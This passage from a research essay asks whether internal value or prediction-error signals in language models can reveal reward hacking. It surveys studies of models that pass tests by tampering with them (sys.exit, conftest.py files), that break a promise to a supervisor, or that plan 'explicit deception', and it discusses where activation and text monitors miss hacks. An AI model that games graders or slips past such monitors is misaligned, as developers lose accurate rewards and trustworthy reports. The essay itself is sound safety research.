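In the first row, the model has not learned that the exploit works, so its reward estimate does not change when it writes the exploit. All of the prediction error comes after the last token, where the policy cannot register it. In the second row, the model has learned that the exploit works but may still try to solve the problem honestly, so its estimate jumps when it uses the exploit. In the third row, the model already predicts full marks from the prompt alone.

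If this is right, a monitor that reads the policy's activations would miss the discovery of the hack and detect it only while it was spreading. Honest attempts would also produce errors during that period. Once it became clear that the model was not using the exploit, the model's value estimate would fall from 0.55 to 0.10, an error of −0.45.

The first row may be too strict. A positive error could appear earlier inside the policy if a model has read about test tampering and predicts that tampering will work on the first attempt, or if an agent runs its tests during a response and gets passing results.

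### The arithmetic of a discovery

The training program's own errors are easier to calculate. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives a common version of the GRPO formula, which subtracts the group's mean reward from a response's reward and divides the result by the group's own standard deviation. If one response in a group of 16 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375) = 0.242. The successful response's advantage is (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about 3.87.

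If k of the 16 responses succeed, each success has an advantage of √((16 − k)/k) and each failure has an advantage of −√(k/(16 − k)).

| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 14 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

A large advantage such as 3.87 means only that success was rare. A model's first honest solution to a hard problem gets the same 3.87. If a group contains one hack and five honest solutions, all six get 1.29.

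As the hack spreads, its advantage shrinks. When 14 of the 16 responses succeed, each successful one has an advantage of only about 0.38, and when all 16 succeed, the advantage is zero. Dopamine responses to juice similarly fade once a cue predicts the juice. A PPO critic's errors would also fade as the critic learned to expect the reward.

Late in the process, the responses that don't hack have the largest errors. If 15 responses overwrite the tests and one tries honestly and fails, the honest one gets an error of −3.87. A monitor that flagged the largest errors regardless of sign would flag the honest response.

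Discovering a reward hack can involve many failed attempts rather than a single lucky success. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, the ability to rewrite the function that tested their code. In the first ten or so steps, many responses rewrote the tests, but most of these included checks that the model's own solution failed. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that could not fail, and this soon dominated training. Both models showed this pattern with five random seeds.

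The early attempts were already intended as hacks but earned little reward, so a monitor that flags unexpectedly high reward would have missed them.

Wu and Tang also found that whether Phi-4-mini returned to hacking depended on how scarce honest reward was. On easier problems, the model kept finding honest solutions and never returned to hacking. When they limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, hacking began sooner under lower limits. This partly supports the idea that hacks begin with large prediction errors, because hacking took over where success had been rare. But honest success on those problems would have been just as surprising.

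Looking at many problems together could help reveal a hack even when no single success is suspicious. An exploit that disables the tests works equally well on easy and hard problems, whereas a model that is learning to solve them usually improves on the easier ones first. A sudden run of unexpected successes on problems of every difficulty would therefore be suspicious.

### How long the mark would last

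The time available depends on how quickly the model learns the exploit. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths prompts that gave away the answer. When the prompt stated the answer directly, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps. The model took longer when it had to work out the answer from an expression such as 3 × 3 + 3. In the run that Beigi and colleagues studied, the hacking rate took about 60 steps to approach its ceiling of roughly 65%.

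Other internal signs of hacking can last much longer. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports signals that often appear before the final output and persist throughout the model's reasoning. Wu and Tang found that activations along a direction for taking shortcuts rose with the hacking rate. These signs are useful, but their persistence is evidence against their being prediction errors, which should weaken as hacking becomes routine.

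### An early rise in expected reward

Hacks might also be recognisable by when the expected reward rises within a response. Wang and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning at several points, forced it to answer, and estimated the reward these early answers would earn. Models that had learned to use a leaked answer could earn the reward after a small part of their reasoning, while honest models needed almost all of it.

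The researchers summarised this in a score called TRACE, the area under the curve of expected reward against the share of the reasoning used. In one maths test, TRACE identified hacks with an F1 score near 1, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. A second model that read the reasoning plateaued near 0.7. On code, the F1 scores were 0.6 for TRACE and less than 0.1 for the second model.

A hack need not produce an early positive TD error, or an honest solution a late one, because value is the chance of success if the model continues normally, not if it has to answer at once. Suppose an honest model solves a certain kind of problem 95% of the time. Its value is about 0.95 from the first token, even though a forced early answer would usually be wrong. A model copying a leaked answer also has a high value from the first token. Both would have TD errors close to zero, and only their forced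 answers would differ.

TRACE therefore measures how much reasoning a model needs rather than value. It can also flag overthinking as hacking, because a model that already knows an easy answer may still write a long justification.

### If internal value follows the proxy reward

So far we have assumed that the model's internal value comes to accurately predict the proxy reward. If so, a finished hack might have an internal value of 0.1 when the model first tries it and 0.95 once the model has learned that it works. With a logged reward of 1, the difference between the reward and the internal value falls from 0.9 to 0.05.

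The prediction error would appear only when the model discovered the hack. A developer who started monitoring a week later, or who looked at a finished model, would see accurate predictions of high reward, the same as in a model that had learned to do the task honestly.

### If internal value follows correctness

Training might instead leave the model with an internal value that reflects whether the work is correct. A hack's internal value would then stay low however often it earned full reward, so the logged reward minus the internal value would stay large.

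The table gives four responses that all earn a reward of 1. The honest breakthrough and the first hack both answer the same hard problem.

| Response | Value at the start | Value at the end | Reward minus starting value | Reward minus final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack on a hard problem | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Honest breakthrough on a hard problem | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Hack on an easy problem | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
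| Ordinary solution to an easy problem | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The developer has to read the value at the end of the response. By then the model has processed the whole solution, so its value can differ between the hack and the breakthrough. At the start it has only the prompt, so its value is the same for every response to that problem. Subtracting that starting value from the reward would give the hack and the breakthrough the same error, 0.9, and would miss the hack on the easy problem.

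In an agent, the best place to measure the value is probably just before the test results come back, because a message that every test has passed might raise the value even if the model had disabled the tests itself.

This gap would solve both problems with the GRPO advantage, since it would distinguish hacks from breakthroughs and would not fade. However, it measures disagreement between the model and its grader, and is no longer a reward prediction error in the model. The developer does the subtraction, using a reward that the policy never receives and an internal value that does not predict that reward.

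It would also work only if the model recognised the hack as wrong, which may take time. Beigi and colleagues gave the same set of hacked solutions to checkpoints from different stages of training. At step 40, the model's reasoning treated 82% of them as correct and 11% as wrong. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and 74% as wrong. If internal value followed these judgements, the gap would be small when the model first encountered the exploit and grow later, whereas a prediction error should start large and shrink.

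That timing might still be early enough. Sustained hacking began around step 164, and the example in which the model admitted its solution was wrong came from step 140.

### When the grader is simply wrong

A large gap can arise without the model trying to exploit anything, because an honest solution may contain a mistake that the tests miss. If the model gives that solution an internal value of 0.3 and the tests give it a reward of 1, the gap is 0.7.

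Beigi and colleagues counted such cases separately as "narrow-honest" solutions, which scored at least 80% on the faulty tests but between 10% and 80% on the complete ones. These solutions became more common before overt hacking took over, so many of the early alarms from a monitor based on the gap might be for ordinary code that had passed weak tests.

The gap can also come from an error in the model's estimate. A model with low confidence in a correct solution might assign it a value of 0.4, which would leave a gap of 0.6. The gap would be negative, at −0.8, if the grader wrongly rejected a correct solution with a value of 0.8.

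A developer would probably want to know about all of these cases, since each suggests a problem with the tests or with the model's judgement. But someone would have to read the response to find out which.

### Which case is more likely?

Some evidence suggests that internal value follows what training favours. After preference training, readings along Jiang and colleagues' value axis rose for arbitrary words. This does not show whether training a model to misbehave would make it assign a higher value to misbehaviour, which is the question here.

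The strongest behavioural evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers studied whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy's documents said that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while another party, such as users, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

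The researchers then measured how much more often the first copy wrote comprehensions than the second and called the difference the grader gap. They gave the grader and the users opposite preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might generalize it to users.

They applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The average grader gap across 14 coding evaluations grew as training went on. The gaps changed much less when the documents involved no grader and instead put users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law in conflict with one another.

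The most striking result came from an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then turned out to need it to finish the task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
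|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Training models to hack also increased the grader gap. Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on exploitable coding tasks. That version's average gap on short Python tasks was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

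Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the grader gap during training could be an early warning that the grader is rewarding something its developers did not intend. They say this needs more work. The evidence for the increase comes from a single run and mostly short tasks, and it is mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations. Fine-tuning on the documents might also have changed more than the models' beliefs about graders.

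These results make it more likely that whatever guides a model's choices comes to follow the proxy reward, but they do not show that the model loses track of what its developers want. In one transcript the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint described its plan as "explicit deception" and then carried it out.

Both cases can therefore hold at once. A model could represent both how likely the grader is to accept a response and whether the response is right, and Beigi and colleagues could read separate directions for the two, with correctness emerging first. A developer's findings would then depend on which direction the probe reads. A general measure of how well things are going will probably drift towards the proxy, since training keeps rewarding the model for satisfying it. Knowledge of whether code works seems more likely to survive, because the model still needs it for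 many tasks and because its judgements of hacks became more accurate with training in the run just described.

If both directions exist, a developer could compare them without using the reward log. A learned hack might have a predicted acceptance of 0.95 and a predicted correctness of 0.1, a difference of 0.85. An honest solution might have 0.9 and 0.8, a difference of only 0.1. This difference would be a better target than a prediction error because it would not fade when the hack became routine.

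### Hacks learned gradually

Flattery and padding are harder to detect, because no single response has to score surprisingly well. A slightly more flattering answer may score slightly higher, and training makes such answers a little more common at each step.

Soubki and colleagues describe this process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can score from the text alone, the change in its average level after one update is

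ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s is how strongly a response shows the trait and ω is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. If responses with the trait become more likely on average, the trait spreads, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

They tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions containing a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When they were right 25% of the time or less, the effect was close to zero. The equation predicted the final change to within 0.033 in every condition.

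Soubki and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking, because their reward never favoured agreement for its own sake. But the equation applies to any trait, including one that a flawed grader favours.

Suppose a grader gives ordinary answers an average of 0.50 and flattering ones 0.52, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 200 training steps, the share of flattering answers rises from 10% to 90%. The average reward rises from 0.502 to 0.518, or by 0.00008 per step. An expectation that updates with a learning rate of 0.1 would lag the average reward by about 0.0008. To measure that average error with a standard error of the same size, a developer would need 62,500 responses, but the entire run would produce only 51,200 at 256 responses per step.

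The training algorithm can still teach the model to flatter, because the advantage is about 0.1 higher on average for flattering answers than for other answers, and that small difference adds up over many updates. A developer could detect this by checking whether flattery correlates with the advantage, but only if they thought to measure flattery.

Even if internal value followed quality perfectly, it would not help much here, because the grader scores each flattering answer only 0.02 too high. The gap between score and internal value would be larger where flattery involves a factual error, as in the medical chats where Wong and colleagues' model could raise its score by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Padding an otherwise correct answer adds no factual error that would widen the gap.

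### Predictions that would separate the cases

These predictions apply to a model trained on tests with a known loophole. They follow from the definitions, and nobody seems to have tested them yet.

| Measurement | If value follows the proxy | If value follows correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Final value of the same hack at successive checkpoints | Rises towards 1 | Stays low, or falls as the model recognises the trick |
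| Logged reward minus final value on hacks | Starts large and fades | Stays large or grows |
| Final value of a correct solution that the faulty tests reject | Falls during training | Stays high |
| Reward minus final value on the first hacks after a fix to the tests | Close to −1 | Close to −0.1 |

The last test resembles withholding juice from a monkey trained to expect it. Beigi and colleagues have already made a similar switch. At about step 180, they copied their model and continued training the copy with the complete tests, without telling it about the change. Hacking fell from 40% of responses to 6% within 20 steps, so researchers would have to measure prediction errors soon after the switch or use a fixed set of hacked solutions.

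Researchers would also need to freeze the value probe before hacking began, so that it did not learn from the faulty tests. Wu and Tang provide some evidence that a frozen probe could keep working. Training barely changed the directions they extracted for shortcuts, deception and awareness of evaluation, with cosine similarities of at least 0.99. However, none of those directions represents value, and both models they tested were small.

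A further control would separate expected reward from familiarity. Researchers could fine-tune another copy of the model to imitate the hacks without rewarding it for them. If the value of a hack rose as much in that copy, familiarity alone could explain the rise.

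## What internal signals have shown about reward hacking so far

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a prediction-error signal inside a language model can detect reward hacking. The probe that Xu and colleagues trained to predict TD errors would be an obvious candidate, but they used it only on problems where correct answers earned the reward.

Most of the other internal signs of hacking that researchers have found are correlates. They are higher in responses that hack, or in models that will soon start hacking, but they don't measure how much reward the model predicts. A correlate found with one kind of hack may not respond to another. A prediction error should respond, at least briefly, whenever the model finds a trick that earns more reward than it predicted.

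### What a model learns before it hacks

The most detailed evidence comes from Beigi and colleagues, who followed models through training, before and after hacking began. The models worked on competition programming problems from CodeContests. They saw the problem statements but not the tests or a list of the loopholes.

The training reward was the share of the incomplete tests that a program passed. A program could cheat by returning the object that counts as equal to everything, by ending the run early with sys.exit, or by adding a conftest.py file, which the testing tool loads automatically. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the complete ones, which did not affect the training reward.

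In the main experiment, the pass rate rose to 86% on the incomplete tests, but on the complete tests it peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. A developer who saw only the training reward would have concluded that the model had become a much better programmer.

The researchers argue that the model first acquires an ability they call PRIME, short for "Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation". It has three parts:

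- Correctness assessment is judging whether a solution does the task.
- Proxy recognition is predicting what the incomplete tests will accept.
- Exploit reasoning is explaining how a wrong solution could pass.

To measure these, they asked each checkpoint of the model direct questions about a fixed set of finished solutions and recorded the activations just before it answered. Two other language models rated the answers from 0 to 5. Because the solutions stayed the same, any change in the scores had to come from the model.

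For each part of PRIME, the direction is the average activation before highly rated answers minus the average before poorly rated ones. The directions were computed once, at step 200, and applied to the earlier checkpoints.

| Part of PRIME | Appears in activations | Appears in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness assessment | Step 22 | Step 27 |
| Proxy recognition | Step 43 | Step 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | Step 96 | Step 103 |

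Sustained hacking began at about step 164, when hacks first made up at least 25% of responses in two consecutive evaluations. So even exploit reasoning appeared about 60 steps earlier.

The order of the three parts looks fairly reliable, since they are at least 20 steps apart. But the activations lead the answers by only four to seven steps, and a slightly different threshold could remove that lead. The directions also come from step 200, when hacking was already common, so a developer at step 43 would have needed directions from an earlier training run.

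The directions seem to represent something real. They distinguished high ratings from low ones with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 on held-out solutions, and above 0.8 on a type of exploit that the researchers had left out when building the directions. Directions built from shuffled ratings did little better than chance.

### Knowledge of the grader is not expected reward

Proxy recognition ratings measure how much detail an answer gives about whether the tests will accept a solution. A detailed prediction gets a 5 whether it predicts acceptance or rejection, and an answer that doesn't discuss the tests gets a 0. The ratings are therefore not a value estimate under the proxy reward, although the term sounds like one.

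Suppose the model gives one program a 0.95 probability of passing and another a 0.05 probability, and explains both predictions well. Both answers get a 5, so the direction separates well-explained predictions from vague ones rather than high expected reward from low. The correctness ratings have the same problem, because a clear judgement that a program is wrong gets as high a rating as a clear judgement that it is right.

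PRIME measures how much the model can explain about its grader, which is a correlate of hacking. It can't supply the internal value that a developer would subtract from the logged reward. The same experiment could provide that value fairly easily, since its fixed set includes solutions that fail the incomplete tests. Researchers would compare the model's activations on solutions it expects the tests to accept with those on solutions it expects them to reject.

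The questions also give the model a lot of help. One describes the evaluator as limited and mentions an incomplete set of tests, and another asks how the solution could pass despite being wrong. The wording was the same at every checkpoint, so it can't explain why the scores rose. But this help makes it unclear why nearly 33% of the exploit reasoning in the answers was missing from the reasoning the model wrote while solving the problems. The model may have been relying on knowledge it did not write down, or it may have worked out the exploit only when asked.

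### Forecasts from quiet checkpoints

The overall PRIME score is the share of the fixed set of hacked solutions for which the model's answers are rated at least 4 on all three parts. It passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether the score helps predict later hacking when the current hack rate is already known. They took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began, sorted them by both measures, and looked at how often the model hacked 20 steps later.

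| Current hack rate | Later rate, low PRIME score | Later rate, medium score | Later rate, high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| Middle band | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

All the checkpoints in the top row looked almost honest, but those with high scores went on to hack in more than a third of responses.

Training time could explain much of this, though. The score rises during training, so the quiet checkpoints with high scores will mostly be later ones. If every run with this set-up starts hacking at around step 164, a developer could predict from the step number alone that a checkpoint from step 150 is about to hack and one from step 50 is not. A fairer test would compare checkpoints from the same step in runs that start hacking at different times. The 200 checkpoints are also not independent of each other, because neighbouring checkpoints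 in a run are similar, and the paper does not state how many runs it used.

*SimHack* (2026) comes closer to that test with a method that simulates behaviour before the training run begins. Its median error in predicting when hacking starts was 11.3% of the onset time, or about 19 steps for a run that started hacking at step 164. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual onsets across training recipes, so it could be used to predict which recipes would lead to hacking sooner.

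### Closing and reopening the loopholes

Better evidence for PRIME comes from an experiment in which the researchers copied the model at about step 180 and trained the copies with different tests. In three copies, they closed two loopholes and left one open. Within 60 steps, hacking had moved to whichever loophole remained, with hack rates between 49% and 61%. Exploit reasoning about that loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before the model began to use it more.

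Training time can't explain this result, because all three copies started from the same checkpoint and trained for equally long. The scores indicated both which hack was coming and when. But the model already hacked often and had learned all three tricks, so this was easier than predicting a model's first hack.

In the copy switched to the complete tests, the hack rate eventually fell to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. Earlier in training, a score of only 0.55 had appeared about 20 steps before sustained hacking began, yet this copy trained for 80 steps with hardly any hacking. A high score therefore shows that the model can explain how to cheat, but not that cheating currently earns reward. A prediction error, by contrast, should turn strongly negative when the hacks stop earning reward, then fade as the model adjusts.

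The researchers then brought back the incomplete tests, and hacking returned to 25% of responses in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. They suggest that the persistent PRIME score may explain the speed. A simpler explanation is that the model had never completely stopped hacking. If 3% of responses are hacks, 39% of groups of 16 responses will contain at least one, so GRPO can reinforce hacking immediately. It had far fewer working hacks to reinforce at the start of the original training.

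Another copy, trained on random rewards, could help decide between these explanations. Its PRIME score fell back towards 0.15, although 4% to 7% of its responses still looked like hacks. If this copy returned to hacking just as quickly once the incomplete tests were back, the PRIME score would not explain the quick return. A slow return would be harder to interpret, because random rewards may have damaged the model in other ways.

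### Removing the PRIME directions

When Beigi and colleagues removed all three directions from the activations, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points. Removing random directions, or directions built from shuffled ratings, had less effect. Accuracy on ordinary coding problems fell only from 61% to 59%, whereas removing a direction for coding success lowered it to 44%.

The directions come from a model judging finished solutions, but removing them also changes what the model does when it writes its own. So the model seems to use something related to PRIME while it works, which partly answers the worry that asking the questions creates the knowledge they are meant to measure.

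Removing the directions made ordinary failures more common and didn't turn hacks into honest solutions. The model also wrote fewer of the partly correct programs that pass only the incomplete tests, so the researchers do not present the removal as a clean way to prevent hacking. The directions may represent attention to the tests in general, which a programmer also needs for honest work.

Larger Qwen models had higher PRIME scores and hacked more. At the end of training, the model with 1.5 billion parameters had a score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%, compared with 0.62 and 48% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.78 and 65% for the 14-billion-parameter model. However, the score does not reliably rank models by how much they hack. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had the highest score in these comparisons, 0.82, but its hack rate of 48% was lower than those of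 the other instruction-tuned models of about that size.

The researchers also report that the score tracks misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. It accounted for 77% of the variation in these answers across checkpoints and began to rise about 45 steps before they did. Both increase during training, so this is weak evidence that one leads to the other.

All of these experiments used coding problems, and the researchers knew about every loophole in advance. Using known loopholes is a reasonable way to study how hacking develops, but a developer who knows about a loophole would normally close it.

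### A classifier for every token

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* describes a more conventional detector, which estimates the probability of hacking at each token. The researchers took three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned one version of each on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a set of examples in which the response games a stated scoring rule.

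They trained SAEs on the activations of both versions, then trained a classifier at each of the last four layers to tell from the SAE features which version a token came from. The monitor averages the classifiers' probabilities over all tokens and layers and raises an alarm when the average reaches 0.5. The researchers tested it on other versions trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data and compared its results with GPT-4o's judgement of each answer. The table gives the F1 scores.

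| Share of hacking examples | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These are good scores, especially for mixtures the classifiers weren't trained on. But the classifiers were trained to recognise versions of the model rather than individual hacks. Text from School of Reward Hacks differs from ordinary instructions in topic and style, and the models probably learned those differences as well as how to game scores. A classifier that detected only style would also give higher readings as the share of hacking examples rose. A useful control would be a third version of the model trained on the same prompts with honest answers.

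How the signal changed over a response also varied by model. In Llama it started high and declined, in Qwen it rose towards the end of the reasoning, and in Falcon the pattern depended on the mixture. A prediction error could follow any of these patterns, depending on when the model's expectations changed. The researchers did not measure expectations, so their monitor detects a correlate of reward hacking that has not been shown to be a prediction error.

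It also provides little evidence about how hacking emerges from reward. The main text describes fine-tuning on examples of hacking, although an appendix lists GRPO as the algorithm. Either way, the training data demonstrated hacking, so the models did not have to discover a loophole and learn that exploiting it was rewarded.

### Shortcuts and gradients

Wu and Tang studied models that discovered hacks on their own, and built their detector without examples from the training environment. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on everyday subjects. In one pair, the first sentence describes a worker who closes support tickets without fixing anything, and the second describes one who solves the underlying problem. They used the difference in activations between the two kinds of sentence to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to taking shortcuts.

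During training, this direction distinguished hacks from other responses with an AUROC of 0.97. Similar directions for wordiness, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57. Directions for deception and for awareness of evaluation rose less, and less consistently.

A developer could build this direction before training starts, an advantage over the PRIME directions. The transfer from office work to code is also impressive. However, many of the sentences mention a metric or an evaluator and how to score well on it, so they are closer to reward hacking than the word "shortcut" suggests. The direction represents a concept rather than an amount of expected reward, so it is another correlate.

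It is unclear where the researchers took the reading. They say the score they used to penalise hacks came from the last token of the prompt. But all the responses in a GRPO group share a prompt, so they would all have the same score and none would receive a penalty. The penalty did reduce hacking, which suggests that the readings came from the responses. The difference matters because a reading from the response can only detect a hack, whereas one from the prompt would forecast it.

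*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIFT, a method that uses gradients. For each response, GRIFT calculates the change in a small set of added weights that would make the response more likely, and compresses this into a short list of numbers, the fingerprint. A clustering algorithm then sorts the fingerprints into two groups. The groups come unlabeled, so the researchers had a language model inspect 16 responses from each to decide which group contains the hacks.

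GRIFT's fingerprint of a response is very close to the training update, but it doesn't measure a prediction error. The training update multiplies the gradient by the advantage, while GRIFT uses only the gradient and rescales every fingerprint to the same length. The same response therefore gets the same fingerprint whether it earned a reward of 0 or 1.

The method reached F1 scores of about 0.8 on programming problems that leaked their answers and on multiple-choice logic puzzles that a model could pass by guessing. On maths problems that leaked their answers, it found hacks from the earliest checkpoints. It generally did better than clustering activations from the same layers, so the gradients seem to reveal something harder to find in the activations.

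GRIFT became less accurate once more than 90% of the responses were hacks, because the clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size, so it put some hacks in with the honest responses.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the main directions of the weight updates changed much more in runs that led to hacking than in clean runs. This is also a correlate of hacking, and it describes a whole run, so it does not identify which responses are hacks.

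### Desperation as a running estimate

The signal that looks most like a value estimate comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who each felt one of 171 emotions. They then ran the model on the stories and extracted a direction for each emotion from its activations.

The researchers measured the "desperate" direction while the model worked on programming tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. One task was to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The reading was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating. It fell after the model passed the tests with a shortcut that worked only for the tested lists.

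Steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more often, and steering towards "calm" made it cheat less. So the "desperate" direction affects hacking as well as correlating with it. In some cases, the model cheated more while its reasoning stayed methodical and showed no sign of desperation, so a monitor that reads only the text could miss it.

The table compares this pattern with two possible signals, using invented chances of passing the tests. If "desperate" is a running estimate of how badly things are going, it should follow 1 minus the value. If it is a prediction error with its sign reversed, it should follow the last column.

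| Event | Value afterwards | 1 − value | TD error, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt fails | 0.5, down from 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Second attempt fails | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Third attempt fails | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Model decides to cheat | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| The tests pass | 1.0 | 0 | −0.1 |

The steady rise over several failures fits the running estimate, whereas a prediction error should shrink as the model comes to expect failure. The fall after the tests passed does less to distinguish the two signals, since both fall at some point. In the table, most of the fall comes earlier, when the model decides to cheat, but a model that doubted its shortcut would keep a low value until it saw the result.

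Anthropic's April 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview gives a clearer example. The model was asked to prove an inequality that could not be proved as stated. The "desperate" reading rose through the failed attempts and stayed high. It dropped when the model settled on proving only a trivial case, with some of the variables set to zero, although nothing in the task had yet indicated whether that was acceptable. The reading spiked again when the model briefly doubted the plan.

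The reading therefore changed with the model's apparent prospects, before any outcome occurred. A TD error can also change at such moments, but it should fall back quickly, whereas this reading stayed high between them. However, the plot averages each reading over the previous 500 tokens, so a brief spike would also look sustained.

In another transcript, a tool returned nothing 847 times in a row. The "desperate" reading rose gradually over a transcript of more than 100,000 tokens, and averaging is a less likely explanation here because the averages covered only 2,000 tokens. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, as the first dozen commands failed. A prediction error would behave more like this, because those failures were the most unexpected. But this is only one transcript, and the reading could have peaked early for many reasons.

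The "desperate" direction is probably best described as an estimate of how badly things are going, but nobody appears to have checked its readings against measured success rates. It may also represent how a person would feel in the same situation, since it was derived from stories about characters and became active when the model read desperate emails from other people. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports that the study drew criticism on social media for treating the model as too human. That criticism matters less for monitoring, which depends on whether the readings help predict cheating.

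A desperation signal should rise when a model struggles, so it may help detect cheating as a last resort. But it would also rise during honest work on a hard problem. If a model had learned to cheat on every task, it might never struggle, and the signal could stay low throughout.

### Spikes before a hack

A brief change just before a hack would look more like a prediction error. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, found something like this in Qwen3.5-27B. The model, which was already trained, worked as an agent on programming tasks with deliberately faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. It passed this way in 42 of the 103 transcripts.

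Meek and colleagues had a language model label the sentences in which the agent moved towards a hack and those in which it declined to hack. They used these labels to build a direction that points from declining towards hacking. Readings along this direction became especially volatile shortly before the agent mentioned a hack or carried one out, so they suggest that the highest reading in a stretch of text may predict hacking better than the average.

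This direction could contain a prediction error. Suppose the agent has a 40% chance of deciding to cheat, and that cheating always passes the tests while declining always fails them. The agent's chance of passing is 0.4 before the decision, then rises to 1 if it decides to cheat (an error of +0.6) or falls to 0 if it declines (an error of −0.4). Subtracting the activations for declining from those for hacking would then capture any signal that represents the error.

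It would also pick out any representation of trickery, which seems more likely to dominate. A tool that translates directions into words gave "trick", "disguised" and "disguise" for the hacking end, and words meaning "confirm" and "correct" for the other end.

Researchers could test whether a signal is a prediction error or a representation of trickery by telling the agent that the grader detects cheating and penalizes it heavily, while an honest attempt that fails scores zero. Deciding to cheat would then lower the expected reward, so a prediction error should change sign, while a representation of trickery should still rise.

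## Would such a signal be useful to those running the training?

Even a genuine prediction-error signal would be worth monitoring only if it gave developers information they could not get more easily from the rewards and the responses.

A prediction-error signal could add only so much, because a frozen model's activations depend only on the text so far, and anything a probe finds in them could in principle also be recovered from that text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) states formally that once a monitor has everything the model read, the activations contain no further information about the outcome. The activations may still make that information much easier to extract.

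An internal signal could help more with forecasting hacks than with detecting them. Whether a response is a hack depends on the task and the response, so a good enough reader could judge it from the text. How often the model will hack 50 steps from now also depends on its weights. These change during training, so the same response can produce different activations at different checkpoints.

### What developers already have

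| Source of evidence | What happens as a hack spreads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward curve | Rises, often quickly | Real improvement can look the same |
| Advantages | Large for the earliest successes, then shrink | Honest breakthroughs look the same |
| Critic errors (PPO only) | Positive until the critic catches up | Honest breakthroughs look the same |
| Hidden tests | Pass rate falls behind the training reward | The hidden tests may be incomplete too |
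| Checks on the text or code | Match a known trick | Someone has to know the trick |
| Language-model judge | Flags more responses | Costs more and makes mistakes |

Running hidden tests takes little compute, so they can serve as a first filter. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, suggests using them to reduce the number of calls to a judge. But the tests miss some hacks, and a legitimate solution may fail them because of a bug. Judges also miss some hacks. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), they tended to classify degenerate solutions as poor engineering instead of reward hacking.

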